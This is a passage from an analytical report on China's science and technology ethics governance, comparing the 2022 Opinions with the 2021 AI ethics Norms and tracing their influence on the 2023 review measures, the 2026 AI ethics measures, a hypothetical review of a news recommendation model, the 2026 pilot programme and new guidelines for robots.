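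Committee approval has a similar gap, because it is compulsory only for work that involves people or laboratory animals. Other projects need either a risk assessment or a review, so a team that trains a model without experimenting on anyone could argue that an assessment is enough. The Opinions leave the details to later rules.

The Opinions begin with Xi Jinping Thought and the Party's centralised leadership of science, and they present ethics as a support for technological self-reliance. The Norms mention none of these, but they call for respect for human rights (人权). The Opinions do not use that term, and their nearest equivalents are human dignity and the rights of participants.

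Both texts warn against too much concern about ethics. Under the Norms, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. The December meeting warned against "generalising" ethical issues, or finding them everywhere. The July draft contained no such warning, but the final Opinions include one for the news media. According to Wu's report, the MOST official Feng Chujian extended it to research institutes and scientists. The government wanted more ethics review, but not enough to slow innovation.

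### Zeng Yi's reading of the Opinions

Zeng Yi, a member of the AI Governance Committee, wrote one of the first responses from the AI field, a commentary in China Science Daily on 22 March 2022, two days after the Opinions. An English version from the AI Ethics and Governance Institute is titled *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology*.

Zeng, a member of the committee behind the Norms, welcomed the Opinions but thought AI was badly prepared for them. Zeng considered it unacceptable that AI research and development had "no clear review system at different levels", and said institutions working on AI should set up ethics review committees as soon as possible and have them supervise high-risk applications. Article 13 of the Norms had called for stronger ethics review six months earlier, but Zeng evidently did not think a system had resulted. The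 commentary refers in general terms to recent norms in various fields, but does not name the 2021 text or present it as a source of the Opinions.

Zeng was more cautious about requiring review of low-risk work. Zeng thought the life sciences could offer useful lessons but that AI raised different problems, and called it "debatable" whether low-risk AI research needed full review at that stage. Zeng suggested a filing system instead, under which developers would presumably register a project without waiting for a committee to approve it. The Opinions allowed something similar, since they accepted a risk assessment in place of a review for much research. Full review of every small AI project would also have required many qualified reviewers, and by Zeng's account the field had hardly begun to organise them. The weakness of a filing system is that someone has to decide which projects are low-risk,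 and the developer has an interest in that decision.

Zeng also thought AI applications could do much better at respecting users' right to know and to choose, especially when handling personal data. The Opinions guarantee those rights to participants in "science and technology activities", which Zeng read as including people who use AI products. This reading is generous, since the clause seems meant for research volunteers, but it would bring the Opinions much closer to the Norms.

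Zeng praises the Opinions for making ethics education "compulsory" for students, but seems to have relied on the July 2021 draft, which used that word. The final text calls ethics education only an "important" part of the curriculum in relevant subjects and encourages universities to offer courses. The review system that Zeng wanted also took time. National rules specifically for AI came only in 2026, when ten government departments issued the guideline described in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

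## How the review rules of 2023 to 2026 used both texts

Government bodies that wrote rules on research ethics after March 2022 based them on the Opinions, not the Norms. The 2026 AI Measures are also based on the Opinions, but some of their principles match the Norms word for word.

### Plans and rules based on the Opinions

By October 2022, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had a plan for carrying out the Opinions. *中共中国科学院党组关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）* (2022), issued by the Academy's Party group, requires applicants for sensitive projects to show proof of ethics review before they receive Academy funding. An institute that has not registered its ethics review committee may not take on such projects. The plan also classes ethics violations as research misconduct, so the Academy can punish them under its existing rules.

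National rules followed in September 2023. Article 1 of MOST's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) names the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and the Opinions as its basis, and Article 3 repeats the five principles of the Opinions in the same order. According to the covering notice, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had approved the text, so the Measures had Party backing separate from that of the Opinions.

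The 2023 Review Measures keep the rule for which AI companies need an ethics review committee, as worded in the Chinese text of the Opinions, but they make review compulsory for more projects. Besides work on people or laboratory animals, compulsory review now covers projects that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The use of personal data now counts as work involving people, so a team that trains a model on such data can no longer argue that a risk assessment is enough without a review.

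For projects involving algorithms, MOST told reviewers to check for fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability. Controllability is not among the five principles of the Opinions, so ideas from AI ethics were already entering the review rules in 2023. The 2019 Principles are as likely a source as the Norms, because they list transparency, reliability and controllability together.

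Cities then wrote their own plans. Shenzhen's plan of November 2024, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案*, cites the Opinions, the 2023 Review Measures and a plan by its province, Guangdong. It repeats the sanctions listed in the Opinions and adds a local one, under which the city rejects applications for municipal research projects, science prizes or honorary titles from anyone who has violated ethics requirements.

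The latest step is the 2026 AI Measures, whose Article 1 names the same law, along with the Opinions and the 2023 Review Measures. Wei Yiming, an industry expert cited in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), describes the 2026 measures as an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework for science ethics.

### Does any official rule cite the Norms?

A search found no official rules that name the Norms as their basis. The AI industry regulations that Shanghai and Shenzhen passed in 2022 refer only to laws and administrative regulations in general. This is weak evidence about the Norms in particular, because local legislatures normally rely on higher law and neither regulation names the Opinions as its basis either.

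Article 3 of the 2023 Review Measures requires people to comply with the law and with "S&T ethics norms" (科技伦理规范). This phrase could include the 2021 Norms, since their Chinese title also contains the words 伦理规范. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 AI Measures keeps the duty to obey laws and regulations but leaves out ethics norms.

The Cybersecurity Law, as amended with effect from January 2026, commits the state to improving AI ethics norms (人工智能伦理规范). The clause is a general statement of policy and does not name the 2021 Norms or make them binding.

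### Two principles in the wording of the Norms

Article 3 of the 2026 AI Measures lists seven principles. The first five are those of the Opinions. The other two are 保护隐私安全, "protect privacy and security", and 确保可控可信, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". Both match headings in the Norms character for character.

MIIT's August 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), had eight principles: the five of the Opinions plus controllability, accountability and respect for intellectual property. The final text dropped accountability and respect for intellectual property and added privacy, leaving seven. Article 15 gives six criteria for reviewing a project, which partly overlap with the principles.

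| Subject | Opinions | Norms | 2025 draft, Art. 3 | 2026 AI Measures, Art. 3 | 2026 review criteria, Art. 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to life | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fairness and justice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable control of risk | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Openness or transparency | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
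| Privacy | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ethical literacy | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Intellectual property | – | – | Yes | – | – |

The table compares headings only, so a text may still address a subject marked with a dash. Five of the six review criteria correspond to headings in the Norms. The sixth, transparency, is used in the Norms' sense rather than the Opinions'. Reviewers ask whether the developer has disclosed how an algorithm works and made the algorithm easier to explain.

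Article 1 of the Norms and Article 1 of the 2026 AI Measures also share the phrase 促进公平、公正、和谐、安全, "promote fairness, justice, harmony and safety", to which the AI Measures add "and responsible innovation". The 2023 Review Measures, the model for much of the AI text, mention only responsible innovation at this point. Four terms in the same order are less likely to match by chance than a single common heading.

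The content under the headings often comes from other sources. The privacy criterion covers the collection, storage, processing and use of data, as well as research into new data technology, in wording almost unchanged from the 2023 Review Measures. The criterion on well-being also follows the 2023 text. Under controllability, reviewers check that a system can withstand disruption and that users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation. The Norms' rights to refuse an AI service or leave an interaction do not appear.

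MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry's official explanation, doesn't mention the Norms. As background, it cites the Opinions, the 2023 Review Measures and a Party meeting in July 2024. A separate answer on how the new rules fit with existing AI policy discusses only binding rules, though it would have been a natural place to mention the Norms.

Given the shared wording, the drafters probably used the Norms or another Chinese text that had copied them. MOST, which had assembled the committee behind the Norms, was one of the bodies named on the 2025 draft. But the wording cannot prove direct borrowing. The 2019 Principles and European guidelines had already covered privacy, control and accountability, and by 2026 these subjects were common in AI ethics. Foreign guidelines can explain why the drafters chose these subjects, but not why they chose the exact Chinese phrases. Whether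 or not the drafters copied the phrases, they bind developers only as part of the 2026 AI Measures.

### A news recommendation model under review

Suppose a private company wants to develop a model that chooses news stories for millions of readers. The project could affect public order, so it falls within the scope of the 2026 AI Measures. The project leader applies to the company's own ethics review committee. If the company has no committee, or its committee can't handle the review, the application goes to a service centre, an outside body that carries out reviews under government supervision.

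The application has three main parts. The plan describes the algorithm, data sources, funding, tests and intended readers. A risk assessment covers possible harms and the measures to monitor and contain them. The project leader signs a promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The committee first decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. A simplified review by two or more members is possible if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or for small changes to an approved project. A new model that selects news for millions of people would hardly qualify. (There is also an emergency procedure, normally limited to 72 hours, for events such as public health crises.)

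Under the general procedure, at least five members must attend, with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The 2023 Review Measures, which fill gaps in the AI rules, require approval by two-thirds of those present, so a meeting of five needs four votes in favour. The members might ask whether the training data favour certain regions or groups, whether readers can adjust what they see, whether logs would let someone trace a bad recommendation, and how the company protects reading histories.

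The committee has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for revision and another review, or reject it, though it can extend the deadline in complicated cases. If the company disagrees, it has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The 2026 AI Measures provide no appeal to an outside body.

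Approval would not be the end of the matter for this company. MIIT names three kinds of system that need expert re-examination:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks

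These are the three AI-related entries on the seven-item list attached to the 2023 Review Measures. The other four concern biology and medicine. The news model belongs to the second kind, so the company applies to the provincial authority. (State-owned enterprises under the central government apply to a ministry instead.) The authority appoints at least five experts, none of them from the committee that approved the project. The experts judge whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The authority has 30 days to reply, and the committee then makes the final decision. The two stages could take about two months, not counting preparation.

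An approved project usually has a follow-up review at least every 12 months, or at least every six months if it is on the re-examination list. The company must also register the project on a national platform. If the risks change greatly, for instance because the company adds a chatbot that argues with readers about politics, the project may need a new review and another re-examination. The committee can suspend or stop the work.

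### The exemption in Article 26

The company might avoid the expert re-examination. Under Article 26, a project can skip it if the authorities already control that type of AI through registration, filing or approval, and that control includes compliance with ethics requirements. The article specifically mentions recommendation algorithms.

Providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise society must already file them with the authorities and carry out a safety assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Han Kun firm. The news model would need both the filing and the assessment. It is unclear whether filing involves a close enough examination of ethics to meet the second condition. If it does, one of the three kinds of system on the list may rarely go to an expert panel.

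The exemption is broader than the one in the 2023 Review Measures, which mentioned administrative approval "and other" regulatory measures but did not name filing or registration. Filing can be a lighter check than approval. MIIT defends the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies, which is reasonable where two authorities would otherwise examine the same risks. But a filing focused on security or political content could replace a broader ethics discussion. The exemption does not cover the first review, so the company's own committee would still have to approve the model.

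The 2026 AI Measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial translation, reports that companies must do so. The commentary is right that review continues after approval, much as it does in medical research.

### Penalties through other laws

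The 2026 AI Measures set no fine of their own for a company that skips the review. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and other rules. Of these four laws, the 2025 draft had named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The additions matter for commercial AI because its most obvious offences are likely to involve data or network security rather than research.

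Penalties are therefore clearest when an ethical failure also breaks one of these laws. If the company uses reading histories without a lawful basis, the authorities can act under the personal information law. The case is less clear if the company handles the data lawfully but builds a model that gives readers a distorted picture of the news. The 2023 Review Measures list unapproved work, forged approvals and work beyond the approved scope as violations, but they too leave the punishment to other rules.

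### MIIT takes charge of AI

Article 29 makes MOST responsible for overall guidance of ethics supervision nationwide, and MIIT, with other departments, responsible for the ethics of AI. MIIT also interprets the 2026 AI Measures, while MOST interprets the general rules of 2023. The two ministries share the re-examination list and the registration data.

Shenzhen had already made a similar division in 2024, with its science bureau overseeing AI research and its industry bureau overseeing the AI industry. The national arrangement makes sense for companies because MIIT already deals with the industry. But research and industry are hard to separate in AI, where one team may publish a model and start selling it in the same week. The arrangement also means that the ministry behind the Norms no longer leads on AI ethics review.

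### The 2026 pilot and the international plan

MIIT started a trial of the new rules almost at once. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the trial would begin in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) described a six-month programme requiring companies and research institutions to carry out reviews.

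Provincial authorities were to nominate one or two cities each for the pilot and conduct at least three expert re-examinations between 1 June and 30 November, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The pilot was also to produce more than five technical standards and a database of ethics cases. Successful regions could expect publicity, funding and favourable policies. These low targets suggest that MIIT was still building the review system and did not expect many high-risk projects to go through it in the first six months.

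On 26 August, Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) quoted vice-minister Xin Guobin as saying that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews, but it gave no results. A news search in early December also found no published results. The pilot had ended only days before, and the cities still had to submit their final reports, so little can be concluded yet from the lack of results.

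China has also promoted its approach abroad. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a plan released in Shanghai on 17 July under the guidance of MIIT and others. The plan, which does not bind other governments, calls on countries to manage ethics throughout the life of an AI system, sort risks into levels and develop "agile governance", each according to its own conditions. MIIT will also work under the plan to narrow the digital divide, a goal of the 2019 Principles that the Norms left out.

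### New guidelines for robots

On 30 November 2026, MOST published ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots, written by the AI subcommittee of the National Ethics Commission. These guidelines are the clearest return to the subjects of the Norms. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists five principles, which cover human well-being, safety and human supervision, privacy, fairness, and responsibility. The first five basic requirements in the Norms cover the same subjects. The guidelines' headings do not include openness or the right to life, which are two of the five principles in the Opinions.

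The guidelines also restore some of the human control that the 2026 AI Measures had left out. Developers must make it possible for people to pause, adjust or stop a robot. Robots designed for long-term companionship must let users end the interaction and the relationship, and developers may not make longer use or stronger emotional attachment a goal. These companionship rules resemble the Norms' right to leave an interaction at any time, but are much more specific. A body from the general ethics system has now taken up subjects that the AI Governance Committee wrote about in 2021. However, CCTV's report does not mention the Norms, and human supervision is an obvious concern for anyone writing about robots, so the overlap may not reflect the Norms' influence.

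More such texts may follow, since the 2026 AI Measures allow learned societies to write detailed ethics norms for AI review. China's first national society for science and technology ethics was founded in Shanghai in late November. According to *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026), the society's president, Mei Hong of Peking University, plans to organise research on ethics norms and guidelines and to promote technical standards. At the founding meeting, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan argued that the field had enough agreement but too little action, because its principles lacked concrete measures.
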